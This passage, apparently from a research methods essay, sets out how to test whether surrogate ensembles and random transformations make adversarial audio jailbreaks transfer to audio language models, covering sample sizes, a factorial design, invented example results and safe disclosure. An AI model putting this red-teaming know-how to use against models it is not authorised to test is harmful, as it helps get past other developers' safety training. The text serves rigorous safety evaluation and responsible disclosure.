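On 50 requests, a rise from 10% to 20% means only ten successes instead of five. If those 15 successes were divided at random between two sets of 50 requests, the split would be at least that uneven about one time in four. An evaluator needs about 200 requests for each attack to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 10% to 20%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With 50 requests, the chance is about 29%.

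Testing both attacks on the same requests can reduce the number needed, because the comparison then depends only on the requests where their results differ. But 50 requests are still too few here. In the best case, the improved attack succeeds on the five requests where the original succeeded and on five others. If the aid had no effect, all five differences would favour the same attack one time in 16, or about 6% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

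Repeating an attempt on the same request provides less information than trying a new request, because some requests are much easier than others. If the results of repeated attempts on a request have a correlation of 0.5, ten attempts provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones. Fifty requests with ten attempts each would then provide as much information as about 91 requests with one attempt each, not 500.

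Testing more requests doesn't compensate for testing few target models. Two thousand requests on one model give a precise result for that model but almost no information about others. Even if an ensemble or transformation made no difference, it would outperform the baseline on all three of three unrelated targets one time in eight by chance.

### A test that could settle the question

An evaluator can test both aids together by switching each on and off:

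| | No random transformations | Random transformations |
|---|---|---|
| **One surrogate** | Plain attack | Transformations only |
| **Several surrogates** | Ensemble only | Both aids |

This design shows whether the benefits of surrogate ensembles and random transformations add up or overlap. Random transformations may work by simulating extra surrogates. If so, they should help an ensemble less than they help a single surrogate. The difference between those two gains, called the interaction, combines four measured rates instead of two, so measuring it as precisely as a single gain takes about twice as many requests.

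The four attacks should get equal computing time. An ensemble of four surrogates that averages over four transformations needs 16 gradient calculations per step, so the plain attack should get 16 times as many steps. If the plain attack stops improving well before then, the evaluator can use the remaining steps to restart it from new starting points. Each attack should submit the same number of files, and the evaluator should choose those files using only the surrogates or a separate validation model.

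To test transfer between families, the evaluator should group models by audio encoder and by language model, then keep whole groups out of the optimisation. Repeating the test with different groups held out would show whether a gain depends on one lucky choice of surrogates. Closed models belong in a separate group, since the evaluator can't check what they share with the surrogates.

Each target also needs the unperturbed recordings and the random-noise control, which makes six conditions. These invented results show why both controls and separate targets matter:

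| Condition | Lenient target | Strict target |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed recording | 30% | 1% |
| Random noise | 48% | 1% |
| Plain attack | 50% | 2% |
| Transformations only | 51% | 5% |
| Ensemble only | 52% | 9% |
| Both aids | 53% | 11% |

On the lenient target, the unperturbed recording already succeeds 30% of the time and random noise adds 18 points, so the plain attack's optimisation adds only two more. The ensemble and the transformations also add little there. On the strict target, the ensemble adds seven points without transformations and six with them. Averaging over the two targets would make the plain attack look fairly successful, at 26%, and reduce the ensemble's gain to 4.5 points. Publishing only the average would hide the gain on the strict target, which is the only result that supports the ensemble.

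With 200 requests and ten attempts at each, the six conditions require 12,000 replies from each target. This is practical, since Cheng and colleagues ran more than 10,000 recordings through GPT-4o-Audio and reported that testing closed models cost about $1,000.

### Running and reporting it safely

A developer can run most of this test without any harmful requests. It could fine-tune copies of several open models to refuse a harmless subject, such as nursery rhymes, and measure how often each attack still produces a rhyme. Refusals added for the test may be easier to overcome than real safety training, so a gain here would still need confirmation. But if neither ensembles nor transformations helped against the easier refusals, the developer would have less reason to test with harmful requests.

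If the developer uses harmful requests to confirm the result, it should test only its own models or models it has permission to test. It should run open models on isolated machines, limit who can read the replies, and delete the replies once people have checked the judge's scores. It should send audio files directly to the models, because playing them through a loudspeaker could also set off other people's devices.

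The published report should give each target's success rate in all six conditions, with the number of requests, the number of attempts and a margin of error. It should also state the measured loudness, the judge's error rate and which models share components. It should include results that show no gain, because otherwise the literature will contain mainly comparisons that showed a gain by chance.

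Readers can judge a gain from these figures without the audio or the attack code. Roh and colleagues withheld their full attack framework and notified affected companies, but they planned to release their altered recordings. Optimised audio needs more caution, because a file that transfers could work on products the attack's developers never tested. The developers should tell affected companies before publishing, give them time to respond, and share the files only with researchers who need them to check the result or build a defence.
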